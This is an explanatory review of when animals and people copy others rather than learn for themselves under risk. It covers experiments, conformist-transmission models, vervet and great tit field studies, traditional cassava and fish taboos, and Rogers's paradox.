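People in laboratory experiments often copy less than would earn them the most. Cruz y Celis Peniche (2026), in *Risk perception is unlikely to drive underuse of social information*, cites a 2021 review that documented 45 instances of this in five kinds of task. It happens even when participants can see what the majority or the most successful players do. One possible explanation is that people distrust information from others, and Cruz y Celis Peniche tested it with 240 adults in the United Kingdom who played an online "Farming Game":

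1. Each participant saw the yields of two crops, ten times each. One group learned by choosing crops themselves. A second group chose which of two players to copy, each of whom grew one of the crops, and then saw that player's yield. A third group did the same, but also saw a picture of each player's wealth, ranging from a basket to an industrial harvester.
2. The participant said which crop was better on average.
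3. The participant then made 20 choices between that crop, whose yield varied, and a new crop with a guaranteed yield. The game did not show the results of these choices.

All three groups saw the same yields and faced equally risky choices. If people distrusted what they had learned from others, they should have chosen the guaranteed crop more often than those who had learned alone, but the difference was not significant.

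The estimates are still consistent with a moderate effect. If a typical participant who had learned alone took the risk half the time, the results imply that someone who copied without seeing the wealth pictures would take it about 49% of the time, with a 95% range from 38% to 60%. Someone who copied and saw the pictures would take it 56% of the time, with a 95% range from 46% to 67%.

The experiment also assumed that people take more risks when they feel surer of what they have learned. The participants did not, so choosing the guaranteed crop may not have been a good measure of distrust. Because Cruz y Celis Peniche assigned everyone to a way of learning, participants could not choose whether to copy, which is the decision people seem to get wrong in other experiments. The demonstrators were anonymous players with invented names. Participants may have treated these players' yields much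 like their own, whereas they might be more suspicious of advice from a real stranger.

Cruz y Celis Peniche suggests that people may explore because it is more entertaining, since in earlier experiments only those who explored got to play the game. The Farming Game was designed to be equally entertaining for all three groups, so it does not test this possibility.

### Losing points and losing everything

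The Farming Game provides little evidence about lethal options because participants had little to lose. They received $3 for taking part and could earn another $2 for getting more than 80% of their answers right. At worst they missed the bonus, and a bad choice never prevented them from making another.

A small chance of death can turn exploring from a gain into a loss on average. Suppose a farmer has 20 seasons left and a familiar crop that yields 10 points a season. An unfamiliar crop has a 30% chance of yielding 12 points every season, and otherwise yields only 5. Trying the new crop once and then keeping the better one gains 40 points if the new crop is good and loses 5 if it is bad, for an average gain of 8.5 points. But if trying it carries a 5% chance of death, the farmer could lose all 200 points the familiar crop would have yielded, and trying it loses about 2 points on average.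 A person who explores freely in a game may therefore have good reason to copy others when choosing which wild plants to eat.

People copy more when a mistake may hurt them, as Lindström and Olsson found using the threat of a shock. But researchers cannot ethically test how people learn about an option that could kill them.

### Risk and the choices of women and men

People may also differ in how much danger it takes to make them copy. Brand, Brown and Cross (2018), in *Sex differences in the use of social information*, studied this with 50 women and 38 men, nearly all aged between 18 and 25, who built virtual spaceships for points. Each participant could then improve their spaceship with parts from a scrapheap, which counted as individual learning, or with parts from spaceships that other people had supposedly built. The researchers told some participants that the scrapheap was risky and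 could raise or lower their score considerably, while copying was safe. For others the risks were reversed, and for a control group both options were safe.

When the scrapheap was risky, women preferred to copy. The odds that a woman would copy were about six times as high as in the control group, although the estimate was imprecise (89% range from about three to 12). Men did not copy significantly more when the scrapheap was risky. In the other two conditions, both women and men preferred the scrapheap, so women were not simply more inclined to copy.

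This fits the cost rule for women, but the group with the risky scrapheap included only ten men. Risk aversion may explain the difference, since the women also described themselves in a questionnaire as less impulsive about risks. However, the questionnaire scores did not predict which individuals chose the risky option. The safe option also had a slightly higher average score, so someone could have preferred it without disliking risk.

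Participants whose first spaceship ranked low were more likely to take a risk than those whose spaceship ranked high, but no more likely to copy, so they did not respond to a poor result as the dissatisfied rats did. Brand and colleagues suggest that men might also turn to copying if the individual option became risky enough, and that researchers could raise the risk in small steps to look for the point at which women and men switch.

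## Following the majority in vervet monkeys, great tits and people

Copying the majority, another rule on Laland's list, is useful to a newcomer that cannot tell which members of a group are skilled. If nearly all the members eat one kind of berry and avoid another, the newcomer can do the same without finding out why. But it will also copy the majority when the majority is wrong.

### A formula for conformist transmission

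Suppose 70% of a group eat red berries and 30% eat blue ones. A newcomer that copies one member at random has a 70% chance of eating red berries. In conformist transmission, the newcomer adopts the majority's behaviour with a probability greater than the majority's share, which here means more than 70%. Boyd and Richerson expressed this in a formula:

new share = p + D p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

Here p is the share of the group that shows a behaviour, and D is the strength of the bias, from 0 to 1. When D is 0, newcomers copy at random and the share stays the same. When D is 1 and p is 0.7, the new share is 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.4, or 0.784.

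The formula assumes that each learner sees three demonstrators, as *Conformity in mate choice* explains. When D is 1, the learner does whatever most of the three do. The chance that all three eat red berries is 0.343 and the chance that exactly two do is 0.441, so the learner's chance of choosing red is 0.784. A learner that followed the majority of five demonstrators would choose red about 84% of the time.

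| Share showing a behaviour | After random copying | After conformist copying (D = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 2.8% |
| 30% | 30% | 21.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 70% | 78.4% |
| 90% | 90% | 97.2% |

The effect builds up as each set of learners becomes the demonstrators for the next. The share rises from 70% to 78%, 88%, 96% and then more than 99%. *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change* uses a slightly different formula and reports that even a weak conformist bias eventually makes the most common behaviour take over. Neither formula includes how good the behaviour is, so a better alternative that only a tenth of the group has discovered will tend to disappear.

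### When a majority knows more than one individual

A majority can be more reliable than any of its members. Suppose one of the two berries is poisonous, and each member of the group has a 70% chance of being right about which. By the same arithmetic as before, the majority of three members is right 78.4% of the time, and the majority of 11 about 92%. But if each member is right only 40% of the time, the majority of three is right 35% of the time, and the newcomer would do better to copy one of them at random.

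The calculation also assumes that the members chose independently. Van Leeuwen, Kendal and colleagues, in *Conformity and its look-a-likes*, attribute the value of a majority to many individuals having learned the same behaviour on their own. If ten members, each 70% reliable, independently chose the red berry, the chance that it is safe is about 99.98%. If one member chose it and the other nine copied, the chance is still 70%. A newcomer sees ten animals eating red berries in both cases and cannot tell them apart from this alone.

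For this reason, copying becomes less valuable as more of the group do it. *Adaptive Trade-offs in the Use of Social and Personal Information* describes the extreme case, in which every animal copies at random and none has accurate information of its own to pass on. Members can also share an error without copying one another. For example, the animals that survive eating a tasty but deadly food can all mistake it for a safe one.

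### Vervet monkeys and coloured maize

The best-known field experiment on following a majority used wild vervet monkeys in South Africa. Van de Waal, Borgeaud and Whiten (2013), in *Potent Social Learning and Conformity Shape a Wild Primate's Foraging Decisions*, gave four groups a choice between pink and blue maize. They made the pink maize bitter for two groups and the blue maize bitter for the other two. According to *Resilience of experimentally-seeded dietary traditions in wild vervets*, by van de Waal, van Schaik and Whiten, the researchers soaked the maize overnight, adding leaves of a bitter aloe to one colour, and offered both colours in adjacent boxes at three monthly sessions. The monkeys learned to avoid the bitter colour. In later tests neither colour contained aloe.

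By then the groups had infants that had never tasted maize. Of 27 infants, 26 first ate only the local colour, according to the University of St Andrews' *Case Study 4*. Live Science's *Everybody's Doing It* reports that the other infant had a low-ranking mother who ate the unpopular colour, probably because she could not get at the popular one, and that the infant ate the same colour as her. The infants therefore seem to have copied their mothers, who usually ate the same colour as the rest of the group. *Similarity in Food Cleaning Techniques within Matrilines in Wild Vervet Monkeys* also found that vervets resembled their mothers in how they cleaned food, with no evidence of conformity.

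Males are a better test because they leave their mothers' group when they mature. Ten of them moved to a group with the opposite preference. Seven ate maize of the new group's colour the first time they ate any there, according to Scientific American's *Cultural Copying and Learning Observed in Monkey and Whale Species*. Nine did so the first time they fed with no higher-ranking monkey nearby. The tenth had become the top-ranking male as soon as he arrived.

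These males had learned that one colour of maize was bitter, but they ate it after joining a group that did. Switching would be sensible if the food differed between the two areas, but dangerous if the new group had just been lucky so far. Because the maize was harmless, the experiment cannot show whether a male would do the same with a food that had nearly killed him.

The groups' preferences also persisted after the food stopped being bitter. High-ranking females almost never ate the colour that had contained aloe. Low-ranking females, who had to take what was left, ate more of it and so found out that it was no longer bitter. Six monkeys left the largest group to live separately in 2012, and three more did so in 2013. When van de Waal and colleagues tested these splinter groups, seven months and more than a year after they had left, the females ate only the colour that their old group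 had preferred.

These females were no longer uncertain about the maize and had nobody to copy, so the researchers doubt that they were still relying on the old group for information. The researchers suggest that the females had conformed to high-ranking monkeys, the majority or both, perhaps for social reasons. But the females may have preferred that colour all along, and eaten the other only when they had no choice.

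### Great tits and a sliding door

Aplin, Farine and colleagues, in *Experimentally induced innovations lead to persistent culture via conformity in wild birds*, studied great tits in Wytham Woods near Oxford. They built boxes of live mealworms, each with a door that a bird could open by pushing the blue side to the right or the red side to the left. Both ways were equally easy and gave the same food. The researchers caught a pair of males from each of eight areas. They taught each of five pairs one of the two techniques, and taught the other three pairs nothing. After releasing the birds, they put three boxes in each area for 20 days. Most of the great tits carried electronic tags, so the boxes could record which bird opened the door and how.

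In the five areas with trained birds, 68% to 83% of the local great tits learned to open the box, compared with 9% to 53% in the other three. Most used the technique the trained birds had introduced. At least one bird in each of the five areas discovered the other technique within six days, but the bias towards the introduced technique still grew by about 14% a day.

To test for conformist transmission, Aplin and colleagues compared the technique each bird used when it first opened a box with the techniques other birds in its group had used at that site in the previous four minutes or so. Random copying would produce a straight line, because a bird whose companions used a technique 70% of the time would have a 70% chance of adopting it. Conformist transmission would produce an S-shaped curve, because birds would adopt common techniques more often than random copying predicts and rare ones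 less often. The S-shaped curve fitted the data much better.

Among 78 birds that used both techniques, eight later switched from the rarer one to the common one, and none switched the other way. Of 14 birds that moved to an area with the opposite tradition, ten adopted the local technique and three kept their own.

The researchers removed the boxes and returned them to some of the areas the following winter. Only about 40% of the birds had been present the year before, but in both of the retested areas with traditions, the birds still strongly preferred the original technique. A tradition can therefore survive the loss of most of its members. That would help preserve knowledge of a rare danger, but this tradition carried no information about which technique was better, because they were equally good.

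### What counts as following a majority

Psychologists use "conformity" to mean giving up one's own behaviour to match a majority, as the vervet males and some of the great tits seemed to do. "Conformist transmission" applies to learners that have no behaviour of their own yet. An animal can also match the majority without either process, because most of the animals it could copy belong to the majority.

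Van Leeuwen and colleagues objected that the male vervets might have followed a rule other than copying the majority. Andrew Whiten and Erica van de Waal replied that copying one monkey at random would be perverse when so many were eating the same colour. They also argued against some other rules, such as copying relatives, because the males had no female relatives in their new groups.

Van Leeuwen, Acerbi and colleagues replied in *A reappreciation of ‘conformity’* that random copying would produce much the same result. Suppose 95% of the residents ate the local colour. If ten new males each copied one resident at random, we would expect nine or ten to switch. Switching is more impressive because the males already had a preference of their own, but van Leeuwen and colleagues suggest that in unfamiliar territory they might have disregarded what they knew and copied anyone, as animals often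 do when uncertain. A male that switched after seeing a single resident eat would support this explanation, but the vervet researchers had no record of what each male saw before he ate.

Later work also suggests that vervets use rules other than following the majority. In *Processing of novel food reveals payoff and rank-biased social learning*, Canteloup, Cera and colleagues (2021) gave two groups a new food and found that the monkeys' learning depended on how well a technique worked and on the demonstrator's rank.

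New males do not always follow the group, either. *Role of immigrant males and muzzle contacts* reports that when researchers gave five vervet groups an unfamiliar food, immigrant males were the first to process and eat it in two groups, and in two others they brought the habit from their previous group. A male's arrival can therefore give a group new information about food.

Random copying was a weaker objection to the great tit study because the birds had seen majorities of different sizes. The main dispute was over how to count a majority. Aplin and colleagues had counted how often birds used each technique, so one bird that pushed the door right six times would outweigh four birds that each pushed it left once. Van Leeuwen and colleagues objected that the four birds are the real majority, and that one bird's repetitions do not add up to the experience of several. This matters when an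 observer needs to know whether a food is deadly, since a single animal may tolerate the poison.

Aplin, Farine and colleagues (2015), in *Counting conformity*, reanalysed their data and found similar results whether they counted birds or actions. They argued that the two measures would give similar results in most natural settings. Morgan, Acerbi and van Leeuwen (2019), in *Copy-the-majority of instances or individuals?*, used a mathematical model to show that the two measures can give different results.

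Another objection was that rules without any conformity can also produce an S-shaped curve. Alberto Acerbi and his colleagues found some such rules when they simulated groups of 100 individuals for *Conformity cannot be identified based on population-level signatures*. Under one, every individual in a group preferred the same one of two behaviours and copied the other less readily.

In *Sigmoidal Acquisition Curves Are Good Indicators of Conformist Transmission*, Smaldino, Aplin and Farine (2018) traced this result to how the simulations began. Each simulation started with half the group showing each behaviour, and the preferred behaviour then spread. The data for shares above 50% therefore came from simulations in which everyone preferred behaviour A, and the data for shares below 50% came from those in which everyone preferred B. Each set formed a straight line, but the lines had different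 slopes and together looked like an S. When Smaldino and colleagues started the simulations with many different shares, the S disappeared. In *Reply to ‘Sigmoidal Acquisition Curves are Good Indicators of Conformist Transmission’*, Acerbi, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2018) accepted some of the detail but maintained that a population's curve does not always prove that its members conform.

The first choices of the great tits remain good evidence of conformist transmission in a wild animal. The vervet males show that a monkey will give up a preference after joining a new group, but not that the size of the majority caused the change. *Conformity and individual preference shape nest material use in zebra finches* calls the evidence from other species "mixed and controversial" and mentions captive chimpanzees that moved between groups without adopting the new group's preference.

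Conformist copying protects more newcomers from a deadly food than random copying does when most of the group avoid it, but exposes more of them when most eat it. If 30% of the group eat the food, 30% of newcomers that copy at random will eat it too, compared with 21.6% of those that follow the majority of three demonstrators. If 70% of the group eat it, conformity raises the figure from 70% to 78.4%.

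### Guppies that kept taking the long way round

Animals can also keep following a group when a better option is easy to find. In *Social transmission of maladaptive information in the guppy* (1998), Laland and Williams trained small groups of guppies to swim to a feeder by either a short route or a long, tiring one. Both routes were open. Each day the researchers replaced one trained fish with an untrained one, until no trained fish remained. Three days later, the groups whose founders had learned the long route still often used it.

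Untrained fish in these groups also learned the short route more slowly than fish that foraged alone. They may have taken the shoal's route just to stay with the shoal, rather than because they were using a rule about majorities. In *Who follows whom?* (1998), however, guppies were considerably more likely to learn what several demonstrators did than what a single one did.

Guppies can learn how to escape by following a shoal without forming a lasting preference for its route. Brown and Laland (2002), in *Social learning of a novel avoidance task in the guppy*, gave guppies two ways to escape. With trained demonstrators present, untrained fish overwhelmingly took the demonstrators' route. Once the demonstrators had gone, the fish used both routes equally but still escaped faster than fish that had never had trained demonstrators.

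People sometimes follow a majority even when they can see that it is wrong. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to judge the lengths of lines after everyone else in the room had given the same wrong answer. Van Leeuwen and colleagues report that in certain settings roughly a third of adults adopt the majority's mistake even though they know better. A wrong answer about a line does no harm, so these experiments do not show that people would eat something they knew to be poisonous because others were eating it.

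### When following others corrects too much caution

Conformity can sometimes correct a shared mistake, though one would expect it to make the mistake worse. In *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias*, Toyokawa and Gaissmaier (2022) studied people's tendency to avoid risky options that are better on average. Psychologists call this the hot stove effect, after a cat that sits on a hot stove once and then avoids all stoves, even cold ones.

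The effect follows from the learning rule in the first section. Suppose a safe option always pays 10 points, and a risky one pays 0 or 30 with equal chance, for an average of 15. A person who starts by valuing both at 10 and then receives 0 from the risky one will lower its value to 7. Under the softmax rule with β at 1, that person will then choose it only about once in 21 choices, so the low estimate can last a long time. A person who receives 30 will raise its value to 16, keep choosing it, and soon learn that it does not always pay so well.

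Using mathematical models and experiments with 585 people, Toyokawa and Gaissmaier found that conformist influence can lead people to take more of these worthwhile risks, even though many of them are biased against doing so on their own. This seems odd, because a group of overcautious people should make each other more cautious. A common model of social influence, which *A Cognitive Computational Approach to Social and Collective Decision-Making* sets out, shows how it can happen:

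chance of choosing an option = (1 − σ) × (chance based on own experience) + σ × nᶿ ÷ (the sum of nᶿ over all options)

Here n is the number of other people who chose the option last time, σ is how much weight a person gives to their choices, and θ is the strength of conformity, with values above 1 favouring the majority. Suppose four of ten other people chose the risky option, σ is 0.3 and θ is 2. The unlucky person who alone would try it once in 21 choices now tries it about once in eight. The increase occurs even though most of the group avoid the option and the person is biased towards the majority, because the group still chooses it more often than the person would alone. Each extra try gives the person another chance to discover that the option is good.

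When an option can be lethal, each extra try adds to the risk of death. Suppose the risky option is a nourishing plant that has a one in 20 chance of killing a person each time they eat it. A person who ate it at one meal in 21 would have about a 62% chance of surviving 200 meals. If the group's influence raised this to one meal in eight, the chance would be about 28%. The caution that lost players points in the game would save lives here, and conformity would weaken it.

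The group's choices would also be a worse guide when a bad choice can kill. In a game, people who do badly with an option stay in the group and choose it less often, so its popularity reflects their losses as well as other people's gains. A newcomer deciding whether to eat a deadly plant can count only the survivors' choices, so the plant will seem more popular than it should.

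## Human food rules for cassava, nardoo and reef fish

Some foods cause harm only weeks or years after people begin to eat them. People who eat them look healthy in the meantime, so others can't tell from watching them that the food is unsafe, and someone who falls ill much later may never suspect it. Many societies have inherited rules for preparing or avoiding such foods. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that people do well to follow these rules even if nobody can explain them, and his best-known example is cassava.

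### How people make bitter cassava safe

Cassava, or manioc, is a shrub whose starchy roots are a staple food throughout the tropics. According to The Conversation's *Cassava*, people domesticated it about 10,000 years ago on the southern edge of the Amazon basin. It grows in poor soil and pests rarely damage it, but it is highly poisonous. The varieties that can release the most cyanide usually taste bitter.

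*Konzo* (Nzwalo and Cliff, 2011) explains where cassava's cyanide comes from. The plant's cells store a compound called linamarin, and the cell walls contain an enzyme called linamarase. When an animal bites the root or a cook grates it, the two mix and the enzyme turns linamarin into acetone cyanohydrin. This breaks down into acetone and hydrogen cyanide if it is warmer than 35°C or not too acidic, or with the help of a second enzyme. The reaction makes the root poisonous, but hydrogen cyanide evaporates easily, so the root can become safe to eat if the reaction happens well before the meal.

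The Tukanoans of the north-west Amazon use a treatment that takes several days:

1. Women peel the roots and grate them, which breaks open the cells and starts the reaction.
2. They wash and squeeze the pulp to separate the juice from the starch and fibre. Much of the poison leaves with the juice.
3. They boil the juice to drive off the cyanide, and then drink it.
4. They leave the starch and fibre to stand for about two days. The mixture ferments and loses more of its poison.
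5. They bake it into flat bread, and the heat drives off more cyanide.

The anthropologist Darna Dufour and her colleagues found that the cyanide content of cassava fell at each stage of processing until it was negligible, according to Mercier and Morin's *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?* This processing takes Tukanoan women about a quarter of their day.

The later steps of processing can remove most of the cyanide, as measurements from two kinds of Brazilian flour show. For one flour, grinding reduced the cyanide content only from 160 to 149 milligrams per kilogram, pressing then reduced it to 68, and roasting to 5. For the other, cooks first soaked the roots, which reduced the content from 321 to 297 after one day and to 64 after four. A cook who stopped soaking after a day would have removed less than a tenth of the poison.

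Processing removes cassava's bitterness before it removes all the cyanide. In a passage reproduced on the website New Liturgical Movement (2021), Henrich imagines a mother who drops the steps that seem unnecessary. Her food still loses its bitterness and she has more time for her children, but years later her family develops chronic cyanide poisoning, which can cause goitre (a swelling of the neck) and nerve damage.

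Whether a small dose of cyanide does harm also depends on the rest of the diet. The body converts cyanide into a much less toxic substance and excretes it in urine, but this requires sulphur from protein, and cassava roots provide very little. A recipe that is safe for one family could therefore harm another that eats less protein.

### Konzo and the difficulty of finding its cause

Cassava reached Africa more than 400 years ago. Since the 1930s doctors there have reported outbreaks of konzo, a disease that permanently weakens or paralyses the legs. It usually develops in less than a week, after several weeks of eating little except poorly processed bitter cassava. Nzwalo and Cliff count 6,788 reported cases up to 2009, about half of them in the Democratic Republic of Congo and most of the others in Mozambique. The true number is probably much higher. Konzo is virtually unknown in Amazonia,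 although many people there eat equally poisonous varieties.

Henrich thinks this is because cassava came to Africa without the Amazonian methods for treating it. But many African communities have effective methods of their own, and outbreaks often begin when people cut them short. In Nampula, a province of Mozambique, a local method of fermenting the roots in heaps can remove up to 96% of the poison. More than 1,000 people there developed konzo during a drought in 1981. Hans Rosling, a doctor who investigated the outbreak, wrote that everyone had always known that cassava needed three days of processing. But the government was paying record prices for processed cassava that year, so farmers sold all they had, came home hungry and ate roots straight from the fields.

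Drought also makes cassava more poisonous, sometimes too poisonous for the usual treatment, so even a family that followed its rules exactly could be at risk. Diet also matters. *Konzo prevention in six villages in the DRC* describes outbreaks in three countries where people of the same ethnic group, living only five kilometres away, had more fish or meat to eat and almost no konzo. A better supply of protein might therefore also help explain why Amazonians escape the disease.

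People can learn from experience that raw bitter cassava is dangerous, because it can cause vomiting and dizziness within four to six hours. The disease konzo is much harder to trace to its cause. *Pattern and Epidemiology of Poisoning in the East African Region* reports 34 cases per 1,000 people in one Mozambican village in 1981. If cases had occurred at random, about four in five households of six would have had none. Cases tend to cluster in families, so even more households probably had none.

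In the Congo, some people thought konzo was a punishment for misusing a magical object. Health workers also blamed the wrong cause at first, a virus in Mozambique and polio in a Congolese outbreak. Researchers still do not know exactly how cassava damages the nerves, and no other source of cyanide is known to cause the same damage. A family that could compare only its own meals and illnesses would have had little chance of finding the cause.

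### Burke and Wills on nardoo

In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke, William Wills and John King ran short of food at Cooper Creek in central Australia. The local Yandruwandha people gave them fish and nardoo, a fern whose spore cases can be ground into flour. When the Yandruwandha moved on, the men gathered nardoo for themselves and ate little else. Wills wrote in his diary that starving on nardoo was not very unpleasant apart from the weakness. He and Burke died, but King found the Yandruwandha again and lived with them until he was rescued.

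For many years people assumed that nardoo contained too little nourishment. *Dispatches from Fern Frontier* (2006) describes a newer explanation, that nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. The explorers' journals record symptoms typical of beriberi, which is caused by a lack of this vitamin, and King had permanent nerve damage in his legs. The two explanations are compatible, and the National Museum of Australia's *Burke and Wills* concludes that the men died of malnutrition and that beriberi hastened their deaths.

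Sources also differ on how the Yandruwandha ate nardoo safely. The museum says their preparation eliminated the enzyme. Friends of the Australian National Botanic Gardens, in *Burke and Wills and Nardoo*, say it eliminated only part of the enzyme, and that a varied diet supplied the missing vitamins. King's survival doesn't show which account is right, because his hosts gave him plenty to eat. In either case, the explorers copied the choice of food but not everything that made it safe.

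### Fish that Fijian women avoid

Ciguatera is a common form of fish poisoning in the tropics, caused by toxins from a microscopic organism that lives among seaweed on reefs. The toxins build up along the food chain, so large predatory fish are often the most dangerous. But most fish of the risky species are harmless, and people cannot recognise a toxic one without a laboratory test. The poison causes diarrhoea, joint pain and strange sensations on the skin, and occasionally death. It can also harm a foetus or reach a baby through breast milk.

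Henrich and Henrich (2010), in *The evolution of cultural adaptations*, studied food taboos in three villages on Yasawa Island in Fiji. In a random sample of 60 adults, 58% had had fish poisoning at least once. Villagers regularly eat the risky species, but women avoid them during pregnancy and, to a lesser extent, while breastfeeding. The researchers asked mothers about 17 foods, including these:

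| Food | Danger from toxins | Women who avoid it when pregnant | Women who avoid it when breastfeeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moray eel, barracuda, rock cod | High | More than 87% | Most |
| Sea turtle | Moderate | 90% | 30% |
| Shark | Moderate | 87% | 52% |
| Octopus | None known | 37% | 13% |
| Freshwater eel | None known | 19% | 5% |

Most women also named red snapper, another highly toxic fish, although it was not on the list. The taboos therefore match the danger closely. Henrich and Henrich suggest that breastfeeding women eat more turtle and shark because they need more food and these species are less toxic, but they admit that they thought of this explanation after seeing the results.

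They estimate that the taboos reduce a woman's chance of fish poisoning by 30% during pregnancy and 60% during breastfeeding. The estimate relies on what 75 women remembered about 269 pregnancies. The women's rate of poisoning was 7% a year in ordinary times, 4.3% during pregnancy and 2.7% during breastfeeding. In the last 28 weeks of pregnancy it was about 4.8%, which seems to be where the 30% comes from. Some women find the smell of all fish disgusting in the first three months, so the later weeks are a better test of the taboos.

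The difference may have other causes. Nearly all the women observed the main taboos, so the researchers could not compare them with women who did not. The rate was also lowest during breastfeeding, when the taboos are weaker. Henrich and Henrich think women may resist the toxins better after pregnancy. If so, the taboos do not explain the whole reduction.

One woman would hardly notice the benefit of the taboos. Women in the study spent an average of 2.7 years pregnant and 4.7 years breastfeeding. Over that time, four women would have about one poisoning between them at the recorded rates, compared with about two at the ordinary rate. Not every poisoning would harm a baby, so a woman could ignore the taboos through all her pregnancies and see nothing go wrong.

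Women learned the rules mainly from their families. Henrich and Henrich report in *Electronic Supplementary Information (ESM) for The Evolution of Cultural Adaptations* (2010) that 77% mentioned their mothers, 61% their grandmothers and 37% their mothers-in-law. Only 4% mentioned their own experience, and all of those women had also learned from other people. In two of the villages, almost a quarter of women had also learned from "wise women", whom villagers respect for their knowledge of medicine and childbirth. Learning from wise women could correct any mistakes families make when they pass on the rules.

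### How much people understand about their food rules

Henrich concludes that natural selection favoured people who "place their faith in cultural inheritance" over their own intuitions. The women's explanations of their taboos give him some support. Some said eating shark would give the baby rough skin, or that moray eel would give it smelly joints. Others did not know what would happen, and a few said "nothing" would. Yet most expected the community to be angry with a woman who broke the rules, and to scold or advise her.

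But the women knew of the danger. Villagers have a category of "poison fish" that includes moray eel, barracuda, rock cod and red snapper, and most adults had been poisoned themselves. Their knowledge was incomplete, however. They avoided sharks and turtles in pregnancy without counting them as poison fish, so understanding the danger could explain only part of the tradition.

Wilson and Dufour (2002) note in *Why "Bitter" Cassava?* that Tukanoans grow mainly high-cyanide cassava even though safer varieties are available. *Reliance Upon a Toxic Staple Crop* suggests that they do so because the toxic varieties yield more, and reports that women choose among varieties mainly by the food they want to make.

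Mercier and Morin argue that the Tukanoans do not need blind faith to keep treating cassava properly. The first steps take the most effort and have the obvious benefits of removing the bitterness and preventing immediate sickness. The last step is mostly waiting, which Dufour told Mercier and Morin gives the bread a sourdough taste and a texture people prefer. A woman could therefore let the mixture stand because she likes the bread, without knowing that this protects her family from slow poisoning.

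This weakens cassava as an example of people copying steps that seem pointless. But it does not show that anyone understood the long-term danger, and people may like the sour taste only because they grew up with it. Mercier and Morin suggest asking people from several cultures to compare bread made with and without the waiting time. If people everywhere preferred the bread made with it, taste alone could have kept the step in use.

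*Manioc poisoning in Africa vs. indigenous Amazonian cultures*, an essay on an online forum, argues that careful observation produced the whole treatment, since cassava poisoning can appear within hours. Such rapid symptoms could explain how people discovered that the root needed treatment, but not how they would have discovered a disease that appears only after weeks of eating cassava that no longer makes anyone sick at once.

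### When inherited taboos protect nobody

A useless food rule can survive in the same way as a useful one, just as people in the laboratory passed on a pointless choice under threat of a shock. About a fifth of the Fijian women avoided pork, and some avoided freshwater eel, probably because it resembles the toxic moray. Those who avoided freshwater eel also agreed less with the other women about which foods were taboo, so they may have received unclear advice and guessed.

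Experience does not always correct such mistakes. *Food Taboos and Cultural Beliefs Influence Food Choice and Dietary Preferences* describes South African women who avoided fish, potatoes and peaches during pregnancy. No research had shown that these foods caused the harm the women feared, but some believed they had seen it happen. Children often fall ill for other reasons, and a mother who has broken a taboo may blame herself.

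People can also easily find a justification for a taboo afterwards. Pregnant Sikuani women in Colombia avoid large carnivorous fish because they fear disease from water spirits. *Fish consumption during menarche, menstruation, pregnancy and postpartum in Sikuani women* notes that such fish accumulate more pesticides and heavy metals. The rule may protect women today, but modern pesticides cannot explain how an older tradition began.

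Henrich's conclusion therefore depends on how often inherited rules are useful and what people give up by following them. Suppose one taboo in ten prevents a 4% yearly risk of a crippling illness, and the rest do nothing. Someone who can't tell which taboos work reduces their risk by an average of 0.4 percentage points a year for each one they obey. That reduction may justify giving up octopus, but probably not all fish, especially for a family that otherwise lives on cassava and needs the protein in fish to detoxify cyanide.

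Knowing why a rule works can also help people change it safely. Nzwalo and Cliff describe a simple method of wetting cassava flour before cooking, which gives the remaining linamarin time to break down and the cyanide time to escape. This greatly reduces the cyanide content, and villagers in parts of Mozambique and Tanzania where water is scarce have accepted the method.

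## Simulated populations in which some choices kill

Someone had to discover that bitter cassava needs days of treatment, and someone has to notice when an inherited rule stops working, but people who only copy do neither. Researchers can use mathematical models and computer simulations to follow a population for many generations as copying spreads through it. They can also make some options lethal, which they cannot do in experiments with people.

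### Who finds out if everyone copies

The anthropologist Alan Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, imagined a species called the snerdwump. Some learn individually, which lowers their fitness somewhat but always shows them the right behaviour for their environment. The others avoid most of that loss by copying a random member of the previous generation, but what they copy may be out of date. Rogers compares the copiers to rats that eat only what their elders eat. Such rats are poisoned less often but can't make use of new foods.

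The online tutorial *Model 18* sets out a simplified version of his model. Suppose every animal has a baseline fitness of 1, where fitness measures how many offspring it is likely to leave. The right behaviour adds 0.5 and individual learning costs 0.2, so an individual learner's fitness is always 1 + 0.5 − 0.2, or 1.3. A copier pays no such cost, so its fitness is

1 + 0.5 × a

where a is the chance that it copies the right behaviour.

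Suppose also that the environment has a 10% chance of changing between one generation and the next, and that a change makes all earlier behaviour wrong. The first copier in a population of individual learners will be right unless the environment has just changed. Its fitness is therefore 1 + 0.5 × 0.9, or 1.45, and copiers become more common because they leave more offspring. But they then increasingly copy other copiers, whose behaviour may date from before the last change. If s is the share of copiers, then on average

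a = 0.9 × [(1 − s) + s × a]

The part in square brackets is the share of the previous generation that was right, made up of all the individual learners and some of the copiers. Solving for a gives

a = 0.9(1 − s) ÷ (1 − 0.9s)

| Share of copiers | Copiers that are right | Copiers' fitness | Mean fitness of the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost 0% | 90% | 1.45 | 1.30 |
| 50% | 82% | 1.41 | 1.35 |
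| 83% | 60% | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| 95% | 31% | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Copiers stop spreading when they are right only 60% of the time, because their fitness has fallen to 1.3, the same as that of individual learners. They now make up about 83% of the population, but the population's mean fitness is the same as it was before anyone copied. This result is called Rogers's paradox because people usually assume that social learning evolved by making populations better off. The population would do best with about 55% copiers, but at that point copiers still do better than individual learners, so they keep spreading.

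When individual learning becomes more dangerous, copying becomes more common, as the costly information hypothesis predicts, but also less reliable. If the fitness lost to individual learning rises from 0.2 to 0.4, copiers spread until they make up about 97% of the population and are right only 20% of the time, and mean fitness falls to 1.1.

Economists' models also predict that people who can watch one another will leave too much exploring to others. The experimental evidence is mixed, according to the review *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making*, although people explored less in groups in several experiments.

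### Copying first and checking afterwards

Rogers pointed out that his model left out several things that might make copying more useful. For example, the snerdwumps in his model are as likely to copy an unsuccessful individual as a successful one. If wrong behaviour killed half of those who adopted it before anyone could copy them, the survivors of a generation that was 60% right would be 75% right, so copiers would do better. Snerdwumps also cannot improve on what they copy, or choose how to learn based on the quality of their information.

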